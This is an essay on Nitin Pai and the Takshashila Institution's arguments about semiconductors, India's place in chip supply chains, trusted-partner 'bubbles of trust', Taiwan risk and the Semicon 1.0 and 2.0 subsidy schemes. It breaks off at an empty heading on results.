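# Nitin Pai and the Takshashila Institution on semiconductors, chip supply chains and India's industrial policy

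## Who Pai and Kotasthane are, and where India stands in the chip industry

Nitin Pai, an Indian public policy analyst, co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, an independent think tank in Bengaluru that also teaches public policy. Pai argues that India should secure critical technologies such as semiconductors through open economic ties with countries it trusts, which he calls "bubbles of trust", rather than try to make everything at home. Since 2021, the Indian government has committed about two trillion rupees to building a domestic chip industry.

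Pai studied electrical engineering at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, took a master's degree in public administration, and worked on technology policy for the Singapore government before moving back to India in 2012, according to *Nitin Pai*, his author profile at Business Standard. He now teaches international relations and public policy and writes a fortnightly column for the newspaper Mint, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai* page. In *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements*, on his own website, he names individual liberty, free markets and reason as the best prescription for a just society. He also lists synthetic biology, space, defence economics and maritime strategy among his subjects, and he treats chips as one part of a wider view about trade and power.

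Pranay Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director, told Schneider and Ottinger in *India's Chip War* that he joined Texas Instruments in 2003 and designed chips there and at Qualcomm. He chairs Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which studies how new technologies change power and security among states. With Abhiram Manchi, an engineer who worked on chip-design software, he wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), a survey of how governments have tried to build chip industries and why several of them failed. The Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane* page also lists papers on a chip partnership among the Quad countries (India, the United States, Japan and Australia), on collaboration with Taiwan and on trade policy for semiconductors.

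Pai supplies the general strategy, while Kotasthane and other colleagues do most of the chip research. The Takshashila Institution's *Siliconpolitik* page lists the team for its chip project as Kotasthane, the research analyst Satya Sahu and the engineer and investor Sanjay Palsamudram, with Manchi among the outside contributors. Pai is not on the list. The page describes semiconductors as "meta-critical", a technology on which other critical technologies depend, and urges India to use its strength in chip design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain. The page gives the institution's position, but the research papers generally give their writers' own views. *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Tripathy, Rajput and colleagues, 2021), which Kotasthane co-wrote, states that its conclusions are not necessarily Takshashila's recommendations.

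### One chip, from design to package

A chip goes through three main stages of production, usually in different countries and often at different companies. A mobile phone's processor, for example, starts at a fabless company, which designs and sells chips but pays another company to make them. Its engineers decide what the processor must do, how fast and on how much power. They then design the circuit using electronic design automation (EDA) software and, often, ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms. The finished design is a data file.

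The file goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, of which Taiwan's TSMC is the best known. In the foundry's factory, or fab, machines print the pattern onto a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, by a process called lithography. Other machines remove or add material where the pattern requires it, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. Engineers call each generation of this technology a node and name it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading edge is now close to 2 nanometres. Mature nodes are older and cheaper but still widely used. Tripathy and colleagues point out that many of the analogue and radio chips in phones, cars and medical equipment come from nodes above 90 nanometres.

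The last stage is assembly, test and packaging. Workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, test them, and enclose each one in a casing with connections for a circuit board. Plants that do this for other companies are called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). According to figures that Tripathy and colleagues take from the American industry association, the processor has typically passed through four or more countries and travelled about 25,000 miles by the time it reaches a phone maker.

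The same paper gives each country's share of sales by stage for 2018, figures that are old but show the pattern. American companies made 58 per cent of fabless sales. Taiwanese companies had 71 per cent of the foundry business and 49 per cent of outsourced assembly and test. The foundry figure leaves out firms that make chips of their own design, so it overstates Taiwan's share of chipmaking as a whole. Some countries also hold narrower positions that are hard to do without. Bhandari (2025) notes in *India's Semiconductor Mission* that the design software comes from three companies based in the United States. Japan is strong in manufacturing equipment and in the specialised chemicals that fabs consume. Writing for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, Kotasthane and Manchi cite an industry estimate that six regions, none of them India, each contribute at least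 8 per cent of the value the industry adds.

### Why the fab costs so much

Bhandari puts the cost of Tata Electronics' planned fab in the state of Gujarat at $10 billion, and that of a packaging plant there by Micron, the American memory-chip maker, at about $2.75 billion. Design needs no plant, but companies still spend heavily on skilled staff, software and licences.

Fabs are expensive partly because of the physical demands of making chips. NITI Aayog's *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's think tank, explains that a slight deviation in a pattern a few nanometres across makes a chip useless. Fabs therefore need cleanrooms, extremely precise machines and an uninterrupted power supply. They also wash the wafers repeatedly in water purer than ordinary treatment can produce, and Tripathy and colleagues estimate that a fab needs about eight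 million gallons a day.

Kotasthane cites Rock's law, the rule of thumb that the capital cost of a fab roughly doubles every four years, so a company that wants to stay near the leading edge has to keep investing. Tripathy and colleagues estimate that the building takes one to two years to put up and that reaching full output takes at least another year. They also estimate that a 5-nanometre fab in India running at 55 per cent of capacity would need at least ten years to break even, even with the subsidy, and by then the technology might have changed completely. A fab can cover such costs only if it stays busy, which means serving several large design companies at once. Kotasthane and Manchi conclude that a government's own orders will never fill a chip factory, although a state can be the sole customer of a space programme.

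### India's place on the chain

India is strong in chip design but has barely begun to fabricate, test or package chips. In his December 2025 talk *Challenges and Opportunities for India-Japan Semiconductor Collaboration*, Kotasthane said that all of the world's top 25 fabless companies by revenue had design centres in India, citing *Assessing India's Readiness to Assume a Greater Role* (2024), a report by the American technology think tank ITIF. The country had no commercial fab for CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, only small facilities for research, defence and other strategic needs. Its presence in testing and packaging was insignificant. That last point is now slightly out of date, since three packaging companies had begun commercial production by the summer of 2026.

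ITIF and NITI Aayog both say India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, a figure NITI Aayog attributes to the electronics ministry. Yet NITI Aayog estimates that imports meet 90 to 95 per cent of India's demand for chips. Imports of semiconductor products rose from $5.7 billion in the financial year 2017 to $30.3 billion in 2025.

Taiwan began with electronics assembly, then moved to chip packaging, fabs and eventually design. Kotasthane told Schneider and Ottinger that India went the opposite way. Before the reforms of 1991, the state controlled imports tightly and reserved some kinds of manufacturing for small firms, later including some electronics. Software escaped most of these rules because it came under the law for shops and offices, which had looser terms for hiring and contracts. Texas Instruments opened in Bengaluru in 1985 and other foreign chip companies followed,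 drawn by India's engineers and low wages.

Kotasthane argues that international statistics understate the value of this design work to India. In the transcript of the same talk, Mizuho India Japan Study Centre's *All-in on Chips* (2025), he explains that data on value added usually credit the country where a company has its headquarters, so a processor that engineers in Bengaluru design for an American firm counts as American output. Not all of this work is routine. He recalls that by the time he joined Texas Instruments, its Indian office was defining chip architectures and had produced an industry-leading digital-to-analogue converter.

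He is right about the accounting, but better accounting would not change who owns the chips. Engineers in a multinational's design centre work to the parent company's specifications. The parent owns the resulting intellectual property, decides what to build next and receives the profits from licences and sales. Bhandari (2023), in *Is India “Ready” for Semiconductor Manufacturing?*, adds that foreign companies set up these centres to hire engineers, not to serve an Indian market, so most of the research went back to their home countries. He cites an estimate that multinationals' research centres generate 55 to 60 per cent of the patents granted by India's patent office across all industries. Other engineers work for Indian service companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, which supply them to chip companies project by project. This work brings in fees and experience but seldom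 leads to an Indian-branded product.

An Indian engineer who leaves to start a fabless company faces different obstacles. Tripathy and colleagues put the cost of acquiring the intellectual property for a design at around $2 million, excluding licences for design software. They found that India lacked a service, common elsewhere, that lets several small firms share a wafer to make prototypes cheaply. Venture capital was scarce, the country's own strategic sectors bought few Indian designs, and engineers who had spent their careers working to other people's specifications had little practice in conceiving a product. India spent 0.65 per cent of GDP on research and development, against 2.4 per cent in China. These findings date from 2021, and the government has since introduced a Design Linked Incentive to subsidise domestic chip design companies.

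Indian chip start-ups that succeed can also end up with foreign owners. Kotasthane's example of a good outcome for a hardware start-up is Steradian Semiconductors, an Indian maker of imaging radar that Japan's Renesas bought in 2022. The sale rewarded the founders and their investors and may well encourage others to try, but it also gave one of India's few home-grown chip companies a foreign owner. Kotasthane compares Indian hardware to Indian software ten or fifteen years earlier, with plenty of expertise and services but no great products.

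### From the state fabs to Semicon 2.0

The Indian state has been trying to make chips, on and off, for decades. State-owned Bharat Electronics Limited was producing germanium transistors by 1959 and moved towards integrated circuits by the 1980s. Semiconductor Complex Limited, a second state firm at Chandigarh, began production in 1984 at a 5,000-nanometre node and later reached 800 nanometres, which Kotasthane says left it only a few years behind the leading edge. It then stalled, which Kotasthane and Manchi blame on a lack of competition, the absence of any incentive to keep investing, and import controls so strict that equipment sat in the ports awaiting approval. The government even ended the overlap between its two firms by confining one to making chips and the other to assembling them. Government departments eventually found better and cheaper chips abroad.

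Attempts to attract private companies fared no better. In 2007 the government offered to cover 20 per cent of a plant's capital cost inside special economic zones and 25 per cent outside them. The offer drew no response, according to Kumar's *Semiconductor fab* (2023). Bhandari thinks the sums were too small for a country whose electronics market was then worth only about $28 billion, and that the policy's delayed rollout did further harm. In a second attempt in 2013–14, the government issued letters of intent to two consortia. One, which included IBM and Tower Semiconductor, withdrew in 2016 for financial reasons, and the government revoked the other's permit in 2019 after long delays with its paperwork (TechHQ, *Does India have what it takes to be a semiconductor superpower?*).

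India's present chip programme, which the government now calls Semicon 1.0, began in December 2021. It had an outlay of ₹76,000 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $10 billion at the time, and a new agency, the India Semiconductor Mission, to run it. The scale was new for Indian technology policy. The outlay was more than 38 times the combined budget of the country's three Chandrayaan moon missions, which Kotasthane and Manchi put at ₹1,977 crore.

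The Union Cabinet approved its successor, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026 with an outlay of ₹1,27,500 crore, about two-thirds more than the first, as ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026) reported. The government brought the scheme into force by formally notifying it on 31 August, according to Business Standard's *Govt notifies ₹1.27 trillion Semicon 2.0 scheme to boost chip sector* (2026). The money is for design, equipment and materials, fabs, packaging, research and training. India's first commercial silicon fab should open in 2028, according to the official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*.

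## Trusted partners or self-sufficiency: Pai's argument and the Taiwan risk

Pai makes the fullest case against self-sufficiency in *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*, a 2021 essay for the Sydney Dialogue, an Australian conference on technology policy. He begins by arguing that for four decades Beijing kept foreign media, technology and software companies out of its market while Chinese firms won large shares of more open ones. He adds that outsiders could not tell where a private Chinese company ended and the party-state began. In his view, China gained power from this imbalance and now uses that power against liberal democracies. Pai objects to the terms on which the world traded with China, not to trade itself, which he regards as the source of every Quad member's prosperity.

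He therefore thinks technological sovereignty, the aim of producing a critical technology domestically, is the wrong response. It is self-defeating because no single country can replicate "the combined genius of the world". Inward-looking policies also tend to grow beyond what was intended and leave a country with less influence abroad. Pai accepts that governments should rearrange supply chains to reduce risk, but he does not say how much domestic production is prudent. His argument is much stronger against a government that wants to make everything than against one that wants to make a few things, such as chips for its armed forces.

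Pai's alternative is the "bubble of trust", named after the "air bubbles" that pairs of countries opened for flights during the pandemic. In a November 2020 Mint column, *India should create bubbles of trust with its geopolitical allies*, he proposed that India deepen ties with one strategic partner at a time and then see whether the bubbles could merge. The 2021 essay applies the idea to the Quad. In it, the trust comes from shared values and geopolitical interests, and the four countries gain because their strengths differ: the United States leads in intellectual property, Japan in high-value manufacturing, Australia in niches such as quantum computing, and India in skilled people. Pai would limit the arrangement to the information industries (chips, networks, operating systems and platforms, and content), which would spare the governments the long negotiations of a full trade agreement.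 Other countries could join later.

Private companies would do most of the work. Governments would build confidence in one another's courts, pay for some technology infrastructure and take common positions on technical standards. Pai wants governments to do more in two sectors, chips and cyber security. For chips, he advises the Quad to encourage joint research, give members preferential access to design tools and strengthen intellectual property protection, "instead of financial support for self-sufficiency". The Hindu ran an excerpt from the essay that keeps the general argument but leaves out this advice.

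The advice suits India, where the price of design software is one obstacle for chip start-ups. It is less useful for manufacturing, because a Quad company with cheaper design tools and better patents would still need a foundry, and in 2021 the most advanced foundries were outside the Quad.

### From bubbles of trust to a chip partnership

By then, Kotasthane had worked out what a Quad partnership in chips might involve. In his April 2021 paper *The Case for a Quad Semiconductor Partnership*, written as a researcher at the Takshashila Institution, he quotes Pai's column and thanks Pai for his comments. The Quad had just set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies without saying which ones it meant, and an American government list named 20. Kotasthane wanted the group to begin with chips, which he called "metacritical" because most of the other technologies depend on them.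 AI needs processors that move data to and from memory faster, 5G networks need new radio chips, and self-driving cars need better sensors and processors.

Kotasthane argues that a country would fail if it tried to make all its own chips, even though their meta-criticality gives it a reasonable motive to try. The first reason is the cost of keeping up. TSMC was planning a $12 billion fab in Arizona for 5-nanometre chips, which would no longer be the newest by the time the fab opened in 2024. The second is that a fab is only one part of the industry. Even Intel, which then made most of the chips it designed, relied on 16,000 suppliers around the world.

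He proposes two more modest aims, neither of which requires any one country to make everything. The Quad should build enough spare capacity into the global supply chain that no adversary can dominate it, and should keep enough expertise at every stage to outpace China and, if relations worsen, restrict its access.

Several of his proposals resemble Pai's. The four governments would jointly fund access to design software, speed up visas for chip engineers, loosen restrictions on technology transfer among themselves and process one another's patents faster. They would also set up research centres for RISC-V, a free and open instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out), so small companies could avoid the licence fees for the dominant designs from Intel and ARM.

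Kotasthane, however, goes further than Pai on factories. He wants a Quad consortium to pool resources, build fabs across the four countries, including some for mature nodes of 28 nanometres and above, and give the members' fabless companies preferential access. The countries would share the plants, so this would not be self-sufficiency. But it would probably take a lot of public money, and Pai does not discuss sharing the cost of fabs in his essay.

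The Quad announced a semiconductor supply chain initiative in September 2021, but its members spent heavily on their own programmes. Harit and Budania (2026), in *The Global Microchip Conflict*, put direct American chip subsidies at $52.7 billion, Japanese incentives at about $65 billion and India's at roughly $10 billion. Kotasthane had listed the pursuit of national self-sufficiency first among the obstacles to his plan, and thought the United States would be most tempted to go it alone. He was right about the obstacle, and that counts against the feasibility of his proposal.

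### How far India can count on its partners

Pai's plan also assumes that the United States would treat India as a trusted partner. Sandeep Bhardwaj, a historian of Asia's international relations, gives reasons to doubt this in *Geopolitical Limits of India's Semiconductor Ambitions* (The India Forum, 2024). The United States helped Japan, South Korea and Taiwan into the chip industry during the Cold War because it was defending them against communism. It opened assembly and testing, the lower end of the chain, to friendly non-aligned countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Even allies could face pressure if they became too successful. In 1986, under threat of a trade war, Japan agreed to restrain its chip exports and open its market.

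India is not a treaty ally and is unlikely to become one soon. It also has close ties to Russia, which Western governments deny advanced chips. Bhardwaj expects these facts to matter little while India builds packaging plants, but much more if it tries to make advanced chips. This is a serious problem for the bubbles of trust, because the Quad's most valuable technology is also the technology Washington would be most reluctant to share. Bhardwaj still does not recommend self-sufficiency, and wants India to integrate more closely with East Asia, where most of the industry is, after years of staying out of the region's trade arrangements.

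India's relations with Washington worsened sharply in 2025, and Pai's position changed. In a Mint column that December, *Creative conservatism can make our foreign policy more effective*, he conceded that India had become more dependent on the United States than the other way round. He still rejected a tilt towards China, arguing that the Americans had what India needed and would trade, though with tariffs, while China wanted only to export finished goods.

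The larger change came a month later in a policy brief by Sharma, Kadiyala and colleagues (2026), *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion*. Pai is one of its five authors, and the brief grew out of a group exercise, so it does not represent only his views. It keeps the phrase "bubble of trust" and cites his Sydney essay, but changes who would belong. The brief recommends that India form twelve small blocs, each for one sector, and leave out both the United States and China while the blocs take shape. It argues that relying on either power for critical supply chains now carries "unacceptable sovereignty risks". India would still seek American capital, markets and technology, with the blocs as a fallback.

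One of the first three blocs would be for AI, with India, France, the United Arab Emirates and Japan as members. They would fund shared computing capacity and could develop open alternatives to American chip-design software and to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its AI chips. In 2021 Pai had wanted the Quad to share its design tools, but by 2026 he was backing a plan to replace them. The Indian government, however, moved closer to Washington the following month by joining Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the AI supply chain (Raja Mohan 2026, *India and the United States*).

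The new blocs are less exposed to American pressure than the Quad, but they are weaker in chips. None of the twelve is devoted to semiconductors, and none includes Taiwan. The Takshashila Institution brief relies on Japan's "advanced semiconductor manufacturing" for the AI bloc's hardware. Kotasthane's 2021 paper found that Japan was strongest in materials, such as silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, and concluded that the Quad as a whole lacked leading-edge manufacturing. Unless that changes, the AI bloc will have to buy its most advanced chips from outside.

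### Taiwan

Relying on outside chipmakers mostly means relying on Taiwan. Harit and Budania report that Taiwan earns more than 60 per cent of the world's foundry revenue and makes more than 90 per cent of leading-edge chips. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. They cite a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war there could cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output.

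Taiwan is a hard case for a strategy of trusted partners because a partner can be trustworthy and still be unable to deliver. In 2020 Pai listed Taiwan among the places with which India should form bubbles, but the Sydney essay does not mention Taiwan. Kotasthane has done the detailed work on Taiwan's chips.

Pai's first answer was to work more closely with Taiwan. In *Complement to Succeed* (2022), Gargeyas and Kotasthane argue that the Indian and Taiwanese chip industries complement each other, because Taiwan is strong in foundries and packaging and India has design engineers. Since other governments were competing for Taiwan's most advanced fabs, they suggest that India aim for specialised analogue fabs at older nodes such as 65 nanometres, where failure would cost less, and cut import duties on the equipment. They see more promise in packaging, which needs less capital and more low-skilled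 labour, and name ASE and Powertech as Taiwanese firms that might move some of this work to India. They add that the two governments could fund joint research centres and make it easier for engineers and capital to move between them. They also propose bringing Taiwan into the Quad's chip initiative.

These are sensible ways to build an industry, but they protect India from a war over Taiwan only if the production they move can continue without Taiwan. Packaging may not meet that condition, because Indian packaging plants depend on imported wafers, as Kotasthane (2025) points out in *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* (*aatmanirbhar* is Hindi for self-reliant). If those wafers come from a Taiwanese fab, a blockade also stops the plant in India.

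By December 2025 Kotasthane was planning for the possibility that Taiwan would be cut off. In *Siliconpolitik v2025*, the slides for his talk on collaboration with Japan, he treats a blockade or invasion as a "black swan", an unlikely event with very large effects. Shortages would last at least two to three years and would extend beyond the newest chips, because TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC also make many older ones. He concludes that India needs flexible sovereign funds, public money it could use quickly to support domestic companies and start-ups through the shortage. It should also pool orders from Indian chip buyers and encourage them to work with foundries outside Taiwan.

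The second proposal has to be carried out well before any crisis. Engineers design a chip for a particular foundry's process and usually have to rework the design to move it, which takes time and money that a start-up may not have. Once a blockade began, TSMC's other customers would be looking for the same spare capacity. A large pooled order, placed in advance, would give Indian companies a better claim on it. This could work for mature chips, where Kotasthane expects a glut. But he also expects a "China shock" in that part of the market, and depending on Chinese fabs would be awkward in a war that China had started. For leading-edge chips, there is little capacity to book outside Taiwan.

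Tata's fab in Gujarat will reduce the risk only slightly. Its technology comes from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, and *Gaining Leverage*, a 2025 column in the magazine India's World, roughly estimates that it will meet less than 10 per cent of India's demand for chips. Because the plant will be in India, Tata could keep it going through a blockade once its own engineers can run the process, as long as materials and spare parts arrived from elsewhere. Before then, a blockade would cut the project off from the people who know the process best, and a Chinese takeover of Taiwan could put PSMC under Beijing's control. How well the fab protects India therefore depends heavily on how much Tata learns and how soon.

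### The case for Indian-owned chips

A government can also cut off supplies without using military force. T.K. Arun, a columnist and former Economic Times editor, bases his case for self-reliance on this possibility. *Not Just Make in India, Chips Need to be Made by India* (Arun, 2025) begins with a 3-nanometre chip that engineers in Bengaluru and Noida had designed for Japan's Renesas, which owns the design. Other Indian engineers were working on a 2-nanometre design that would belong to ARM.

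Arun thinks foreign ownership matters because India could not always buy the chips. The Dutch company ASML stopped selling its most advanced lithography machines to China because they contain American technology and Washington objected. He argues that TSMC, even if it built a fab in India, would likewise obey an American order to stop supplying Indian customers, because a company cut off from the dollar system cannot survive. He imagines India being unable to get chips for its missiles from foreign-owned plants in India while those plants remain free to sell to Pakistan.

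An Indian partner would not necessarily protect India from an American ban. When Intel announced plans to work with the Tata group, Arun (2025) warned in *Why Intel’s Chip Deal May Undercut India’s Push for Self-Reliance* that Tata does so much business in the United States that it would have to comply too. Membership of the Quad has not been much protection either. The Biden administration's January 2025 limits on AI chip exports, since rescinded, exempted 18 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Arun notes that India was the only Quad member that did not get the best terms.

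Kotasthane and Manchi distinguish between supply access (being able to obtain a technology) and capability ownership (controlling the knowledge and rights behind it). Bubbles of trust mainly improve access. Arun argues that access lasts only as long as the supplier's government allows it, even if the factory is in India.

Arun blames protection for letting Indian companies make easy profits without doing research, and he does not want to return to the protected state firms of the past. Pai, as an advocate of free markets, might well share that complaint. Arun wants India to more than quadruple its research spending, to at least 3 per cent of GDP, and to put some retirement savings, with the savers' consent, into venture capital. His model is China, which responded to American bans by developing its own chips and equipment. Washington then relaxed some of the bans, in his view to keep Chinese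 developers on American hardware.

If Tata, his own example, would have to obey Washington despite being Indian-owned, ownership alone is not enough. An Indian company could own all the rights to a chip but still rely on American software to design it and TSMC to make it, and a ban could cut off either. To be safe from bans, India would need its own design software, equipment, materials and fabs. Kotasthane observes that even Taiwan is not self-sufficient, since it relies on Dutch lithography machines and on American and European customers. China has come closer, but Bhardwaj puts its investment between 2014 and 2024 at nearly $100 billion, about ten times the outlay of the programme India launched in 2021. China's experience does show that a country can gain bargaining power long before it becomes self-sufficient.

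Sharma and Prasad, two of Pai's co-authors on the 2026 brief, address the threat of denial directly in *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*. They argue that India should learn from its past experience of technology bans and collaborate more, to build "foundational strengths while it still can". They concede a good deal to Arun by allowing that the opportunity may not last, but they disagree about how India should acquire capability. Arun fears that foreign partnerships will remove the urgency of building it, while Sharma and Prasad see them as the way to build it. Either view could be right about a particular deal, depending on whether Indian engineers learn to do something they could not do before.

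Kotasthane, who also expects more export controls, makes a more specific proposal in his slides: India and Japan should support open-source design software, processor designs and graphics chips. No government can easily withdraw a design that anyone may copy, so open technology would give India some of the security of ownership without requiring it to invent everything itself. But it would not give India a fab, and open tools would have to improve a great deal to compete with commercial ones.

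Arun may overstate the problem for weapons. Kotasthane argues that defence depends less on cutting-edge silicon than on compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride, which is used in modern radars and electronic warfare equipment. He recommends long-term contracts, official accreditation for trusted foundries and a government commitment to be the first buyer. A modest domestic compound semiconductor industry would address part of Arun's missile scenario and cost far less than a complete chip industry, but it would not help an Indian company that needs the latest processors to train an AI model.

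## Should India pay for chip factories?

The Indian government pays up to half the cost of a chip plant because it considers chips too important to leave almost entirely to imports. When the government approved Semicon 2.0, PMIndia listed the programme's aims as economic growth, national security through more resilient supply chains, and leadership in critical technologies. NITI Aayog's roadmap projects that the Indian chip market will reach about $200 billion by 2035, and describes the gap between that demand and India's small output as both a strategic weakness and an opportunity. The roadmap gives priority to mature nodes, compound semiconductors and packaging, with leading-edge fabs as a long-term aspiration.

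The economics columnist Swaminathan Aiyar thinks India is moving too soon. In *Are subsidies for silicon fabrication plants liable to be wasteful 'revadis'?* (2022), whose title uses the prime minister's word for unwarranted handouts, he argues that fabs need a 50 per cent subsidy because India has no comparative advantage in them. His example was a $20 billion project that the Vedanta group and Taiwan's Foxconn were planning in Gujarat. Subsidising half of it would have used up the whole $10 billion programme and taken more than the central government had set aside that year for its rural employment guarantee. Fabs are increasingly automated and create few jobs directly. Aiyar would rather India imported wafers, processed them at home and encouraged fabless companies like Qualcomm and Nvidia. He accepts that India must build fabs eventually, once its industry is large enough to make them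 viable.

Aiyar also reports that Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, was the policy's most vocal opponent. According to Aiyar, Rajan worried about the government's production-linked incentives, especially the fab subsidies.

Aiyar gets some of the technology wrong. He treats a fab as a producer of raw silicon that other plants turn into chips, which makes importing wafers look like an easier substitute than it is. Importing finished wafers would leave India with only testing and packaging. His point about jobs is stronger. According to the official project list, India Semiconductor Mission's *Investments*, Tata's fab at Dholera in Gujarat will cost ₹91,526 crore and create about 20,000 jobs, or ₹4.6 crore per job. Tata's packaging plant in Assam should need only about ₹1 crore per job.

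Comparative advantage is a weaker objection when the purpose of a subsidy is security, because a government should expect to pay something for a safer supply. The government still has to show how much security the money buys.

Kotasthane accepts the subsidies but rejects self-sufficiency as their purpose. In his April 2025 essay for The Week, he argues that India should build a strong presence at several stages of the supply chain so that other countries depend on India too. On this view, a fab can be worth paying for as one of those stages. He expects the effort to take decades, as it did in Taiwan.

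Pai preferred cooperation to subsidies in his 2021 essay on bubbles of trust, so he and Kotasthane agree about the goal but differ about the means. The gap is narrower in practice because India is subsidising partnerships, an option Pai left out by treating cooperation and subsidy as alternatives. Eight of the ten projects on the official list depend on a foreign company for their technology, such as Taiwan's PSMC at Dholera and Japan's Renesas at CG Semi's packaging plant.

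### How the subsidies work

Under Semicon 1.0, the central government pays 50 per cent of the eligible cost of a fab or packaging plant. It pays *pari passu*, or alongside the company's own spending, during construction. Gupta and Kabra explain in ThePrint's *What it really takes to build an Indian Silicon Valley* (2026) that the payments depend on milestones, which limits the government's losses if a project stalls.

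State governments then add their own support. Gujarat pays a further 40 per cent of whatever the centre pays, or another 20 per cent of eligible costs, and offers cheap land and power. Andhra Pradesh adds 60 per cent. Gupta and Kabra estimate that total public support can reach 70 to 80 per cent of a flagship project's cost. A company that puts up only a fifth or a quarter of the money has less reason to avoid a doubtful investment. Construction milestones do little to correct this, because a company can meet them without having customers for its chips.

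Semicon 1.0 supported design companies differently, through the Design Linked Incentive. The scheme reimbursed up to half of a company's eligible spending, capped at ₹15 crore, and later paid a small percentage of its sales. A start-up therefore had to find the money first and claim some of it back, which favoured companies that already had capital.

Kotasthane compares the two programmes in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (2026), a post on the Takshashila Institution's website. The main rates are below, and those for Semicon 1.0 include the government's September 2022 revisions.

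| What the government supports | Semicon 1.0 | Semicon 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon fabs | 50% of capital cost | 40% |
| Compound semiconductor fabs | 50% | 35% |
| Display fabs | Up to 50% | 35% |
| Packaging plants | 50% | 35% for advanced packaging, 25% for older methods |
| Chip design, before sales | Up to half of spending reimbursed, maximum ₹15 crore | Seed funding up to ₹15 crore, then government equity or royalty financing |
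| Chip design, after sales | 4–6% of net sales | 9% of net sales |

The new programme also pays 30 per cent of the capital cost of plants that make equipment and materials, and up to 75 per cent of the cost of research and training projects. Its conditions for silicon fabs favour large groups. The India Semiconductor Mission requires an investment of at least ₹20,000 crore, capacity for 40,000 wafers a month and annual revenue of ₹7,500 crore. An applicant must also own or license a production-ready process. Since no Indian company runs a commercial silicon fab, most applicants will need a foreign partner.

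### What the Dholera fab costs the government

Dholera is by far the largest project. A 2025 answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, confirms its investment of ₹91,526 crore and capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month. The central government agreed in March 2025 to pay half of the eligible costs, according to ThePrint's *India Semiconductor Mission, Tata group firms sign fiscal support pact*. If the whole investment were eligible, the central government would pay ₹45,763 crore, or 60 per cent of the Semicon 1.0 outlay.

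The true figure is probably lower. The centre will pay ₹10,255 crore for Tata's packaging plant in Assam, according to ThePrint's *Tata's semiconductor plant in Assam to get Rs 14,044 cr govt incentive* (2026). That is about 38 per cent of the plant's official cost, which suggests roughly a quarter of the investment did not qualify. At the same proportion, the central payment for Dholera would be about ₹34,600 crore, or 46 per cent of the Semicon 1.0 outlay. Gujarat would add between ₹14,000 crore and ₹18,000 crore.

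In return, Kotasthane puts the fab's output at less than 10 per cent of India's demand for chips. The two percentages show how expensive self-sufficiency would be, although they are not directly comparable, because the subsidy is a single payment and the fab should run for many years. The new programme aims to meet 75 per cent of domestic demand by 2030, according to a news agency report, *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). Even if Dholera met 10 per cent, India would need about seven more fabs like it. At the new 40 per cent rate, they could cost the centre up to ₹2,56,000 crore, twice the budget of Semicon 2.0.

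S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's most senior official, spoke in July of adding four to five fabs, according to *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). The Dholera fab will have taken about three years from its subsidy agreement to its opening, so a fab that signed an agreement in 2027 would open around 2030 and reach full output later. The 75 per cent goal looks out of reach unless the government also counts imported chips that Indian plants only package.

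### Kotasthane's verdict on Semicon 2.0

Kotasthane reviewed the four chip schemes the government launched in 2021, and several of his objections concerned design. The government had put the Design Linked Incentive under the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state-run body that he thought had a conflict of interest. The scheme favoured products that were nearly ready to sell in volume and required companies to stay majority Indian-owned for three years. Kotasthane wanted the government to fund any design company registered in India, because he expected design skills to come first and Indian-owned intellectual property to follow. T.K. Arun would presumably disagree, because he thinks Indian ownership is the whole point.

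By April 2025 Kotasthane was also warning that the Dholera plant would take at least four years to begin production and would have a high defect rate at first. He was more hopeful about packaging. But he warned that Indian plants could be made uncompetitive by high tariffs on imported wafers and materials, and by India's absence from the latest World Trade Organization agreement on information technology products. He also opposed any rule that would confine Indian-made chips to the Indian market, and still doubted that C-DAC could support innovation in chip design on the necessary scale.

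His August 2026 post on Semicon 2.0 is much more favourable, as its title suggests. Kotasthane finds several of his earlier concerns answered:

- Start-ups can now get seed money as they reach milestones, instead of waiting for reimbursement.
- The numerical limit on foreign investment has gone, and companies owned and controlled by overseas citizens of India (people of Indian origin with foreign passports) can apply for commercial design support.
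- The India Semiconductor Mission runs the whole programme, with C-DAC only assisting on design.
- Research and training have budgets of their own, which can cover running costs as well as equipment.

He also welcomes the higher rate for advanced packaging, which combines several small chips in one casing. Chip companies increasingly rely on it to improve performance as circuits become harder to shrink.

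Some of the old problems remain, in a new form. C-DAC will run the bidding for strategic chips, such as those for defence and telecoms, and will co-own the resulting designs. Kotasthane thinks this will put off venture capitalists, who want a start-up to own its intellectual property outright. The test of Indian ownership and control remains for commercial chips, so he got only half the reform he wanted. Companies must also keep their intellectual property in India, although foreign investors often ask start-ups to move it to places such as Delaware or Singapore. The rule gives India some protection against foreign export controls, but start-ups may raise less money as a result.

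He also worries about the government's new role as an investor. Most start-ups fail, but India's auditors and anti-corruption agencies can treat a loss of public money as a sign of wrongdoing, so he expects officials to be overcautious. He suggests that the government match the investments of private venture funds and let those funds choose the companies and negotiate the price. In 2021 his main worry was the design of the schemes, but now it is whether the India Semiconductor Mission can manage ten categories of support, along with shareholdings and royalties.

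### Results by late 2026

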